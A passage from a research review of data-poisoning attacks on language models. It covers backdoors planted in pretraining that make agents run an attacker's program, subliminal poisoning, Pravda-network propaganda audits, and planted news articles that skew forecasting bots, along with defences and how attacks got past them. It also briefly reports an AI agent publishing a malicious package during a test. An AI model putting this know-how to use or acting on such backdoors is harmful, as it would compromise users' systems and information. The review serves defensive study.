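| 26,000 | 65M | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 60,000 | 150M | 0.001% | +4.7 | +3.1 |
| 104,000 | 260M | 0.001% | +6.5 | +4.2 |
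| 260,000 | 65M | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 284,000 | 709M | 0.001% | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3B | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 600,000 | 150M | 0.01% | +16.0 | +5.3 |
| 1.0 million | 260M | 0.01% | +15.1 | +2.9 |
| 2.6 million | 65M | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 709M | 0.01% | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3B | 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 6.0 million | 150M | 0.1% | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 10.4 million | 260M | 0.1% | +19.6 | +4.9 |
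| 28.4 million | 709M | 0.1% | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 52 million | 1.3B | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before instruction tuning (fine-tuning on example requests and answers), the shift grows with the number of poisoned tokens and levels off at about 20 points. Two models that differed tenfold in both size and poison rate, but saw about 270,000 poisoned tokens each, shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points. At about 2.7 million poisoned tokens, the same two sizes shifted by 18.6 and 17.6 points. However, the 1.3-billion-parameter model shifted by 11.2 points with 520,000 poisoned tokens, while the 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16.0 with slightly more. That gap could be noise, or the larger model's extra clean text may have diluted the poison a little. The number of poisoned tokens still predicts these results much better than the poison rate does.

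After instruction tuning, model size matters more. With about 270,000 poisoned tokens, the 65-million-parameter model kept 5.5 of its 9.5 points, and the 709-million-parameter model kept 1.5 of its 11.1. The largest model ended between 2.3 and 3.3 points above the clean one at every dose, even though the highest dose was 100 times the lowest. With 20 test pairs per rivalry, differences that small could easily be due to chance. Most of this poison looked like a chat between a user and an assistant. When Graf and colleagues removed the speaker labels to make it read more like an ordinary comment, the largest model ended 0.3 points below the clean one.

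This doesn't establish that fine-tuning always removes planted preferences. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* reports a consistent bias after fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Those models were trained on 100 million poisoned tokens, and the two teams used different fine-tuning data and questions, so it's hard to tell why the results differ.

If each comment were about 50 tokens long, like Graf and colleagues' test comments, 250 comments would contain about 12,500 tokens, half the smallest dose in the table. To reach 284,000 tokens, an attacker would need about 5,700 comments in the final dataset, and would have to post roughly 140,000 at the survival rate estimated earlier. That dose would move a 709-million-parameter model by 11 points before instruction tuning and 1.5 points after it.

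### Making an agent take an action

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behaviour, a backdoor meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They trained models of 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then followed the backdoor through several stages of clean training, which turned each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. These stages used the same kinds of fine-tuning as Olmo 3, with command-line tasks for the reinforcement learning.

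Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of trigger. A string of rare characters works only if the attacker can place it somewhere the agent will read it. A file path containing a company's name is more worrying, because it could appear in a user's own request. The agent attempted each of about 1,000 test prompts 32 times. Their main measure counts a prompt as a success for the attacker if any attempt contained the malicious command. This suits an agent that encounters the trigger often, but it overstates the risk of a single encounter, so the table also gives the rate per attempt.

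| Model size | File path, any of 32 attempts | File path, per attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Models trained without poison never produced the command. Poisoned agents almost never produced it without the trigger, and they did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. The average success rate rose with model size, although all three sizes were trained on the same amount of poison. Success rates also varied widely between runs, ranging from 24% to 84% among the three 1.7-billion-parameter models with the file path.

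The form of the poison made a large difference. Hu and colleagues wrote some of it as sample conversations in which an assistant gives the malicious command, and some as ordinary documents that state the rule as a fact. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the file path, the documents achieved 92.7% and the conversations 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning easily overwrites conversational habits but leaves intact what looks like factual knowledge. A defender who filters out only text that looks like chat transcripts would miss the more effective poison.

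Much smaller doses had little or no effect. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single run of the 4-billion-parameter model, or 0.07% of attempts. With 250 documents, the finished agent never gave the command in any of five runs. These results contradict Souly and colleagues less than they appear to, because the documents were much shorter. They averaged about 200 tokens (0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, divided by 2,500), so 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens, against 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The 2,500 documents are a fairer comparison because they contained about 500,000 tokens. That much poison rarely made the agent give the command, although it reliably made Souly and colleagues' models produce gibberish.

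The remaining results show no clear threshold. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the 1.7-billion model reached 20.8% and the 4-billion model 0.8%. Three other 1.7-billion models were trained on about ten times as many documents and averaged only 4.0%. Most of the lower doses had one run each, so chance could account for much of this variation. For the file path, Hu and colleagues tested the 4-billion model with 250 documents and about 500,000, but no number in between, so their strongest attack could start to work anywhere in that range.

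After clean fine-tuning, larger models kept more of the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' study but less of the brand preference in Graf and colleagues' study. One possible reason, which neither team tested, is that clean fine-tuning changes how a model answers general questions but never includes the trigger, so it doesn't correct the model's response to the trigger.

### Poison that doesn't contain the behaviour

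Someone who read the poisoned text in any of these attacks could in principle see the problem, but indirect poisoning makes a model learn something that never appears in its data. According to Souly and colleagues, *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz et al., 2025) presents a method that teaches a model to give chosen responses to chosen prompts without showing them in the training text. The method uses gradient-based optimisation, a search that repeatedly adjusts text according to its calculated effect on a model. The attacker presumably needs a suitable model to run the search on, so this takes more skill than posting comments. However, a filter that looks for the planted behaviour in the training text would not detect it.

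Text written by a language model can also pass on a trait unrelated to what the text is about. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those lists became fonder of owls too. The effect nearly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different model families, which suggested that an attacker would have to know which model the victim started from. An attacker could easily guess this if the victim were fine-tuning a popular open model.

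In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found a version that works across model families. They told a teacher model to answer ordinary requests briefly while feeling positive about Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They then removed an answer if it matched any of about 100 search patterns for the subject, or if another language model detected a positive attitude towards the subject in it. The remaining answers looked harmless. For example, when asked what an API is, the teacher wrote, "A software intermediary."

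Other models were fine-tuned on these answers and asked 50 variations of "Name your favourite …". GPT-4.1, trained on answers from Google's Gemma-3, named Reagan 80% of the time, Catholicism 64%, the United Kingdom 50% and Stalin 33%. Models trained on clean answers almost never named them. A language model that knew exactly how the attack worked flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers. Having another model reword every answer lowered the rates to 60% for Reagan, 44% for both Catholicism and the United Kingdom, and 8% for Stalin. The strength of the attack was hard to predict. The Reagan data worked 96% of the time on Qwen3-14B and 6% on Gemma-4-12B.

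The main experiments used entirely poisoned data, which is realistic only if a team takes a whole fine-tuning set from an untrustworthy supplier. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean answers, the share of poisoned answers mattered more than their number. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Souly and colleagues found the opposite pattern for backdoors.

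### When clean data dilutes poison

Adding clean data can make poison more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts from a user named Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists for users with other names, the student answered 72% of Michael's questions in German and none of anyone else's. Training on the poison alone for the same number of steps had no effect.

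Another test kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the share that was poisoned. The model gave no German answers when none of the lists were poisoned, 59% at the peak, when 30% were poisoned, and none again when all were. So the poisoned share can matter, but increasing it doesn't always strengthen the effect.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the data don't show which one predicts German. Training tends to link German to the task, and that link has no effect when Michael later asks for a story. The clean lists contain the same task without the German teacher, so the name becomes the better predictor. The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. In a small image classifier, adding correctly labelled digits raised the success rate of a backdoor from 9.8% to 60.5%.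 The effect depends on having a trigger and enough poisoned examples.

These results are compatible if clean data dilutes poison only when the two teach the model conflicting things. Clean text that lacks the trigger doesn't conflict with a backdoor, and similar text can even help the model learn when to use it. Draganov and colleagues' mixtures had no trigger, and their clean answers were the same kind of text without the hidden attitude, so every clean answer presumably counteracted the poison. On this view, a team should count poisoned items when worried about backdoors, and calculate their share when worried about a general slant in a small fine-tuning set. Graf and colleagues' brand preferences are harder to explain this way, since they had no trigger but still depended on the number of tokens. Perhaps so few web pages compare Citroën with Renault that the clean text did little to counteract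 the poison.

### Applying the results to a large model

Nobody has published a test of this kind on a model of frontier size. Souly and colleagues' largest model had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, while Olmo 3's pretraining used about 23 times as much text. Their result held over a 20-fold range of model sizes, which makes a sudden reversal just above that range seem unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about models hundreds of times larger. Developers also now train many models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Souly and colleagues tested at most double that ratio, and only for their two smaller sizes.

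Fine-tuning is a bigger gap in the evidence. Souly and colleagues tested their pretraining backdoors before any fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues went furthest, but their reinforcement learning used only 200 tasks, far fewer than a commercial developer would use, and their training included no midtraining stage. No experiment has shown a few hundred ordinary web pages producing a complex behaviour in a finished model. The failures at 250 documents don't rule this out, because those models were small and the agent backdoor grew stronger with model size.

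A developer can narrow this uncertainty for its own model. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* proposes planting harmless backdoors in a real training run at several doses and testing them at the end. A backdoor could simply make the model reply with a particular nonsense word. Few teams can afford to repeat a large run, but a team could use several unrelated triggers at each dose to see how much the results vary by chance. Testing after every stage of training would show which stage weakens the backdoor. For a fine-tuning set, the team should mix the planted examples into the real data before testing them, because Clarke and colleagues' 5,000 lists would have passed if tested on their own.

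## Judging reports of poisoning outside the laboratory

Most of the experiments above used researchers' own copies of data and models. Reports of real attacks are harder to judge, because outsiders can't see what a commercial developer trained on. Four questions show how far the evidence in such a report goes:

- Did someone publish hostile text?
- Did a crawler or a search engine collect it?
- Did it change a model's answer?
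- Did the change come through training or through live search?

Showing that a crawler saved a false page doesn't show that a model was trained on it, because the developer's filters may have discarded it. A model may also process a false page without repeating its claims. To show that the page changed an answer, a researcher needs to estimate how the model would have answered without it. It is easier to tell whether a false answer came from training or search. A link in the answer suggests search, as does a claim newer than the model's training data. If the model still gives the false answer without search, the answer came from training or the model made it up.

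### What the Pravda network published and where it went

The most studied case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian news sites tracked by the Finnish company CheckFirst. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026), by CheckFirst's Nelly P., counts 15.0 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages between June 2023 and 28 October 2026. According to DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), the sites copy Russian state media, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and official websites, and rely heavily on machine translation. They produce no original reporting.

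Press reports usually put the network's output at 3.6 million articles a year, a figure that Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) gives for 2024. CheckFirst now counts 6.8 million for 2025 and 5.2 million for the first ten months of 2026. Subtracting these from the total leaves about 3.0 million for June 2023 through the end of 2024, so 3.6 million looks too high for 2024 alone, unless it includes duplicates that CheckFirst removed. Either way, the network published millions of articles.

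*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. The English Pravda site had 2.4 million articles by October 2026, so Common Crawl had probably saved a few percent of the site at most.

Some larger counts may be too high. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched Common Crawl for 306 domains associated with the network and found 1.97 million non-English documents for 2024 alone. But about a third of all the documents he found were in Ukrainian and another third in Slovak. Ukraine and Slovakia each have an established newspaper with "Pravda" in its name, and the search probably caught both. In a footnote, Brandizzi classes only about 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda, which would reduce the 2024 figure to about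 53,000. He also found 21,998 documents from these domains in the high-quality part of Nemotron, a training set made by the chip company NVIDIA. Applying the same percentage gives about 590, though it may not hold for filtered text. It still seems likely that some propaganda got past the quality filters.

DFRLab also tested whether archived propaganda had reached a finished model. It gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without chat training, the opening sentence of an article and checked whether the model continued with the real text. The model reproduced almost word for word an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times in 2023. The model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

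The RT result is good evidence that the article was in the training data, but it doesn't show that the model would repeat the story to someone who asked an ordinary question about biological laboratories. The failure with Reliable Russian News is weaker evidence that the site's pages were absent, because models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data and can learn from a page without being able to reproduce it. The test couldn't cover the Pravda network because the model's knowledge ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

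DFRLab nevertheless predicts that the archived Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models. Forty thousand pages is far more than the 250 documents that created a backdoor in the laboratory, but those documents all trained the model to give one response to one trigger, while the Pravda pages are copied news on many subjects.

### Why the audits disagree

Researchers audit chatbots by asking them questions and examining the answers. Some count the answers that repeat a false claim. heise online's *Poisoning training data* describes the design of one such audit, run in early 2025 by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The peer-reviewed *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reused some of NewsGuard's questions. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a later test that the US broadcaster ran with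 NewsGuard. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) chose topics with little reliable coverage for its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports an audit by the British think tank Demos, which used claims from a Russian organisation under sanctions.

Other auditors count answers that cite a Russian source, whether or not the answers are false. They include the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) and NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, which published Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies's *LLM grooming, measured* (2026). The German broadcaster NDR looked specifically for Pravda links, according to the Czech site Centrum.cz.

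| Audit | Questions | Systems or answers | What the auditors counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, described by heise online | 15 false stories from 150 sites | Ten chatbots | Repeated the false story | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts about Kremlin claims | 416 answers, four chatbots | Supported the false claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | The same | The same | Cited a Pravda site | 8% |
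| NDR, described by Centrum.cz | 30 queries | Not given | Cited a Pravda site | 2 of 30 |
| ISD | The war in Ukraine, five languages | Four chatbots | Cited a source attributed to the Russian state | Almost 20% |
| Demos, described by Nilsson-Julien | 50 claims from ten articles | Five models | Endorsed the claim or treated it as legitimate | 16.6% |
| NPR | 30 questions on 15 false stories | Six chatbots | Failed to debunk the story clearly | About 25% |
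| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 128 answers from each of two models | Repeated the claim, with or without a caveat | 70% and 71% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | The 2026 Latvian election | 18,263 answers, four assistants | Cited a source owned or influenced by a hostile state | Russian 34.6%, English 9.8%, Latvian 4.0% |

The choice of questions probably explains most of the spread, and its effect shows up even within a single audit. Alyukov and colleagues put each of their 13 prompts to the chatbots 32 times. Three prompts concerned broad claims that major outlets had debunked, and none of those 96 answers cited Pravda. The other ten prompts, five of them from NewsGuard, asked about narrow or obscure claims and produced all 34 Pravda citations in 320 answers, or about 11%. A different mix of the two kinds of prompt could have given the same chatbots a citation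 rate anywhere from 0% to 11%.

GDI used only narrow questions. One was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, a capture that Russian state media had announced and mainstream outlets had not covered. GDI's 70% therefore describes what the two models do when a search returns little except the claim. It doesn't measure how often people ask such questions.

GDI's definition of repetition is also broad. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the Volnoye claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation. GDI's scheme counts an answer like that as repeating the claim. GDI also reports how many of the repeating answers presented the claim as true, which gives a figure closer to what most readers would call a failure:

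Mistral Large: 0.71 × 0.48 ≈ 34% of all answers  
Claude Sonnet 5: 0.70 × 0.28 ≈ 20% of all answers

The answers also varied when GDI repeated a question. It asked Mistral about Volnoye eight times, and the replies ranged from a flat yes to a statement that no evidence existed. If GDI asked every question eight times, the 128 answers cover only 16 questions, a small sample for estimating a general rate.

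Some reports count affected chatbots instead of affected answers, which makes the result look worse. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) found that four out of five chatbots cited Kremlin-funded or Kremlin-aligned sources when asked four questions each. If each answer had a one-in-three chance of citing such a source, about 80% of chatbots would do so at least once in four questions (1 − (2/3)⁴). NDR found two citations in 30 queries, or 7%, but with so few queries the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 22%.

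Language had little effect in ISD's audit. ISD's *Talking Points* reports that Russian sources appeared in 12 of 60 results for Spanish and Italian and 9 of 60 for German and French, while questions about peace talks drew twice as many as questions about refugees. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found a large language effect because they included Russian, which ISD did not, and a search in Russian finds more pages from Russia. They also describe the answers as generally factual, so 34.6% is the rate of exposure to state-linked sources, and far fewer answers were false.

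Results also depend on which product is tested. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model available only to developers. NPR found that the summaries above search results did worse than chatbots. Unlike most audits, NPR's also included a comparison with ordinary search. It counted a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the false story uncritically. Chatbots left the story unchallenged less often than search engines did. Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. That is a fair reason not to treat NPR's percentages as everyday error rates, but it hardly affects the comparison, since chatbots and search engines faced the same questions.

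None of these audits used a random sample of the questions people ask, and the choice of questions greatly affects the results. If one in a hundred questions about the war were like GDI's, and the model answered all the others correctly, Mistral's rate would fall from 34% to 0.34%.

### Estimating how many people see such answers

American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* is an attempt to get from audits to real exposure. The researchers, a US group that studies disinformation, multiplied four quantities for the European Union:

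people who use chatbots for news × Ukraine's share of searches × prompts per visit × 18% ≈ 504,000 answers a month

They took the number of news users from a Reuters survey, Ukraine's share from Google Trends, the prompts per visit from a study of chatbot use, and the 18% rate from ISD. They call the result a conservative minimum, mainly because they assumed each news user visits a chatbot only once a month.

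The other factors could make the estimate too high. Google Trends measures a topic's popularity relative to other topics, so Ukraine's share depends on what the researchers compared it with. ISD's rate counts citations of Russian state sources, and some of ISD's questions were deliberately biased towards Russia, which raised the rate. Calling every such answer "Russian-influenced" overstates the evidence.

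Dividing by 18% gives about 2.8 million Ukraine-related answers a month. In Alyukov and colleagues' audit, 1% of answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. At that rate, about 28,000 answers a month would do so. Both estimates are weak. The 1% rate comes from questions that researchers wrote, but a chatbot company could measure the rate in a sample of its own users' conversations.

### Training or live search?

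Meduza's headline attributes NewsGuard's 33% figure to training data, but the audit can't establish that. According to Nukta's *Russian disinformation 'infects' AI chatbots, researchers warn*, seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles directly, so at least some of the false answers probably came from live search. Timing can be even clearer evidence of live search. Wannenmacher (2026), in *Russische Medienfälschungen*, relays a NewsGuard finding that Google's AI summary presented a fake article attributed to the French magazine Le Point as true three days after the fake appeared, which is too soon for retraining to be the cause.

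Researchers can look for an effect of training by turning search off. The Institute of the Estonian Language did this when it tested 60 models on 75 questions about Russian propaganda. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* and *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) describe the benchmark. Claude models ranked highest, and Mistral's were in the bottom third. Another Claude model scored the answers, which could have biased the results towards Claude models, although disinformation experts checked its judgements. Even if the ranking is right, a low score isn't evidence of poisoning, because a model may have learned Russian talking points from openly published state media, or its developer may have done less to teach it to challenge false premises.

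NPR describes a *Nature* study that fits the state-media explanation. Models gave more favourable answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English, and the researchers attribute this to the government's control over Chinese-language media. If the influence came through training, it did not require a network of fake sites.

The operator of a chatbot can also change its answers directly. Centrum.cz reports an audit by Ihor Samokhodskyi in which Alice, the chatbot of the Russian company Yandex, supported Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its answers in Russian and refused to answer 86% of the questions in English. When asked about the Bucha massacre, Alice generated a true answer and then replaced it with a refusal. An auditor who saw only the final text might have blamed the refusal on the training data.

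There is good evidence that the Pravda network's articles were published and collected, and some evidence that live search brings the network's claims into answers to narrow questions. Nobody has shown that training on the articles changed a deployed model.

### LLM grooming or data voids?

The American Sunlight Project calls the mass production of false stories to influence language models "LLM grooming". Its researchers suspected this motive because the Pravda sites were unpleasant for people to use. An NDR journalist who analysed the German edition also concluded that its main audience was chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues think data voids are a simpler explanation that better fits the chatbots' answers. A data void is a topic with few reliable pages, so a chatbot that searches for it finds whatever someone has chosen to publish.

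They argue that if grooming worked, Pravda citations would appear in answers to all kinds of questions, but they found such citations only in answers to narrow ones. They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full prompts and scoring rules, and for counting answers as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as disinformation.

Their evidence supports voids as an explanation for citations, but it is less informative about training, because a model that had learned Pravda's claims in training could repeat them without citing anything. Copilot gave nearly all the Pravda links, but Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported disinformation (13.5% of its 104 answers). Those answers could have come from other websites or training data, or the chatbots could have invented them. Alyukov and colleagues say they can't rule out invention, but they consider it unlikely because several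 chatbots made the same errors.

Sadeghi, who also co-wrote the NewsGuard report, argues in *AI and Data Voids* (2025) that propagandists deliberately exploit gaps in coverage. If so, the two explanations overlap, because groomers use the voids. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda sites copy everything, including stories that Western media cover thoroughly, and that a network looking for voids would be more selective. I doubt this settles the question, because copying everything, at 18,000 articles a day, is an easy way to fill gaps without first finding them.

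The Latvian audit fits neither explanation well. Pravda accounted for only 1% of the citations of hostile sources, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions. These citations were most common on well-documented topics, where a void can't be the cause. They also didn't increase before the election, when a coordinated campaign might be expected to intensify. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame how the assistants select sources in Russian.

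An experiment could distinguish between these explanations better than another audit. Researchers could take a set of narrow false claims, publish reliable articles about a random half of them, and compare the chatbots' answers a few weeks later. If voids are the main problem, the answers should improve for the claims with new articles. NPR reports that Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found more errors where reliable sources are scarce, which is consistent with that explanation. Removing the hostile sites may not be enough. When GDI blocked 191 of them from Claude's searches, it found no clear change in how often the answers agreed with the claims, though it compared only 34 pairs.

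### The Social Design Agency's plans

Leaked documents can show intent more directly than the design of a website. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes Bloomberg's review of 73 files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under US, UK and EU sanctions. The files date from May 2023 to April 2026 and contain plans to influence both search engines and chatbots through Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks.

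A German project supposedly already had 200,000 web pages, according to a planning document from January 2026. The project's goals included editing 100 articles a month for search engines and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms a month. Outsiders can't normally train a company's model, so "train" presumably means getting the platforms to read the articles. The German news site t-online, whose findings appear in Watson's *Geheime Dokumente enthüllen*, gives a target of about 500 edited articles a month for AI platforms. The 100 and 500 figures may refer to different goals in the same plan.

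Baker and Bengani used old domain records to confirm that 42 websites in the agency's screenshots had existed. They also found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia, which a web host suspended on 9 June, two days after the country's election. The German document doesn't name its sites, so outsiders can't check whether those 200,000 pages were ever online or whether a crawler saved them.

The agency also has a motive to exaggerate. Alyukov and colleagues note that Kremlin campaigns inflate their influence to justify their budgets. The agency credited one false story about Ukraine's president with 86 million views, 10 million of them from its own contractors. Baker and Bengani report no effect on any model. Yet OECD's *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes the campaign as "directly influencing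 AI outputs", when the leak described a plan to do so.

### Protest poisoning and unauthorised uploads

Some people poison data openly, as a protest. Nightshade, a tool from Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago, lets artists alter their pictures before posting them. The changes are hard for a person to see, but a model that trains on enough altered pictures of dogs may start drawing cats when asked for a dog. In the laboratory, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt one prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator. The developers want to make training on unlicensed pictures expensive enough that companies would rather pay artists.

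VentureBeat reported that Nightshade was downloaded 250,000 times in the five days after its release in January 2024. The count shows demand for the tool, but it doesn't measure how many altered pictures artists posted or how many of those a developer used. There appears to be no public evidence connecting a fault in a deployed image generator to Nightshade.

Poison Fountain, which started in January 2026, has a broader aim. According to The Register, its anonymous organisers see machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and ask website owners to feed the project's faulty text and code to AI crawlers. The survival rate that Zhang and colleagues measured makes the threat to code models plausible, but there seems to be no documented case of a deployed model getting worse because of Poison Fountain. Developers can also use the service to collect samples and train a filter on them.

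At least one AI agent put code in a public repository without authorisation in 2026. Anadolu Agency reported in July that an Anthropic model had released a malicious package on PyPI, a public index of Python software, during a misconfigured security test, and that the package ran on 15 systems. AI developers train models on public code, so such a package could enter a training set, but no training data is known to have been affected.

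## Protecting forecasts that read the news

Chatbots that search the web can repeat a false claim within days of its publication, without anyone retraining them. Forecasting programs that read the news face the same risk on every question, and a wrong probability is harder to recognise than a false sentence. In the experiment that produced the Tether example, Lu and Zhang measured how much planted articles can shift such a program's forecasts and how well three defences work.

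### How articles become a probability

The program searches for news with the question itself and with five short queries that the language model writes. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers, and the search returns the 20 closest articles. The program rates the articles for relevance, and its basic version keeps at most ten, all rated at least 4 out of 6. The program summarizes each article in at most eight bullet points. Before settling on a probability, the model lists at least three reasons for "yes" and three for "no" and rates their strength. The program reports the median of five forecasts.

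The model rates how relevant an article is but never checks whether the reported event happened, so an invented article written to answer the question does well at every step. The search found Lu and Zhang's planted articles 84% of the time. The forecast moved by 0.26 on average when a planted article ranked first in the results, and by 0.08 when the highest-ranked one was seventh or lower.

Many working forecasting bots have a similar design. For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 prize-winning bot builders from an AI forecasting tournament. The tournament's starter template gets its news from one commercial service, AskNews, and reports the mean or median of several forecasts. Builders can change this, but because they share a template, one false article in that feed could reach many bots. The bots also post their reasoning publicly, which could show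 an attacker whether the article had influenced their forecasts.

### What the planted articles did

Lu and Zhang took 500 questions with known outcomes from ForecastBench, a public benchmark for forecasting programs. Two-thirds of the questions came from Polymarket. The news archive held 17.4 million English articles from about 10,600 publishers. To keep the program from reading about events after the forecast date, they dated each article by when a crawler saved it, because the printed dates ranged from 1995 to 2029.

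The researchers tested three forecasters built on small open models. The basic forecaster used Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The "calibrated" forecaster used the same model, with instructions to rely on base rates (how often such events happen) and to distrust single-source reports. It read at most five articles, all rated 5 or 6. The third forecaster used the basic design with Hermes-3, an 8-billion-parameter model from another family.

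Language models give somewhat different answers each time, so Lu and Zhang ran each forecaster twice without planted articles. The basic forecaster's two answers differed by 0.06 on average, and 12% of its forecasts crossed 0.5 by chance. As a placebo, they also added five articles per question that gave equal weight to both outcomes. These neutral articles alone pushed 30% of the basic forecaster's low forecasts above 0.5.

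The main measure was the share of eligible forecasts that flipped. A forecast was eligible if it started on the opposite side of 0.5 from the attacker's target, and it flipped if it ended on the attacker's side. With articles arguing for "yes", one fabricated article flipped 56% of the basic forecaster's eligible forecasts, three flipped 70%, five flipped 74% and ten flipped 89%. The false content accounts for less than the full 56%, since some of those forecasts would have flipped anyway. Subtracting the chance rate leaves 44 percentage points, and subtracting the rate for five neutral articles leaves 26. There was no placebo test with a single neutral article, but the effect of one false article probably lies between those two figures.

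In another test, each forecaster read five fabricated articles that argued against its original conclusion. The articles flipped 69% of the basic forecaster's answers and 73% of the calibrated one's, which was 46 and 50 percentage points more than neutral placebo articles did. The calibrated forecaster's average Brier score worsened from 0.184 to 0.372 with the fabricated articles and to 0.227 with the neutral ones. Roughly 0.04 of the increase therefore came from reading extra articles of any kind, and 0.145 came from the fabricated claims.

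Damage to a single question is much harder to see in an average. The attack on the Tether question raised the basic forecaster's Brier score there from 0.0225 to 0.9025, while the market price at the time, 0.09, would have scored 0.0081. Averaged over all 500 questions, the attack adds only:

(0.9025 − 0.0225) ÷ 500 ≈ 0.002

If Tether had been the attacker's only target, the basic forecaster's average would have gone from 0.250 to 0.252, which no operator would notice.

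### Publisher names and stricter filtering

Lu and Zhang gave the same fabricated articles three kinds of publisher label and found almost no difference, though a person would probably trust a Reuters report more than an unknown blog. The average shift was 0.215 with the names of major news agencies, 0.212 with obscure websites and 0.214 with the outlets most common in the archive, so an attacker doesn't need to impersonate a known outlet.

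The summary step may be partly responsible. The instructions for the bullet points call for details that help with the forecast and don't mention the publisher, so its name may have been dropped before the model made its forecast. An operator could test this easily by adding the publisher's name to every bullet point. Even if the name then affected the forecast, the operator would still need to verify it outside the model, because an attacker can type any name.

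Stricter relevance filtering also failed to help. The calibrated forecaster read fewer articles and scored better on clean news than the basic one, but planted articles moved it further, by 0.22 instead of 0.18 after subtracting the placebo. The stricter filter had removed genuine articles faster than false ones:

Basic forecaster: 4.1 planted articles out of 10 read = 41%  
Calibrated forecaster: 3.7 planted articles out of 5 read = 74%

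The calibrated forecaster also had different instructions, so this comparison changes two things at once. Its clean forecasts were lower too (0.39 on average, against 0.49), which left more room for an attack to raise them. The difference between the flip rates, 74% and 77%, is within the margin of error. It therefore isn't certain that strict filtering makes a forecaster more vulnerable, but a filter for relevance clearly doesn't protect it.

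### Three defences and when they fail

Lu and Zhang tried three defences on the basic forecaster. The table shows the share of eligible forecasts that flipped to "yes". Without a defence, five articles flipped 74% of these forecasts, compared with 12–13% that flipped by chance.

| Defence | Attack it handled | Flipped | Attack that got through | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow-list of publishers | Five articles from obscure sites | 14% | Five articles bearing the names of allowed publishers | 77% |
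| Separate forecast from each article, then a median | One article | 18% | Five articles | 52% |
| Perplexity filter | Five articles of ordinary machine-written text | None got through | Five articles of less predictable machine-written text | 67% |

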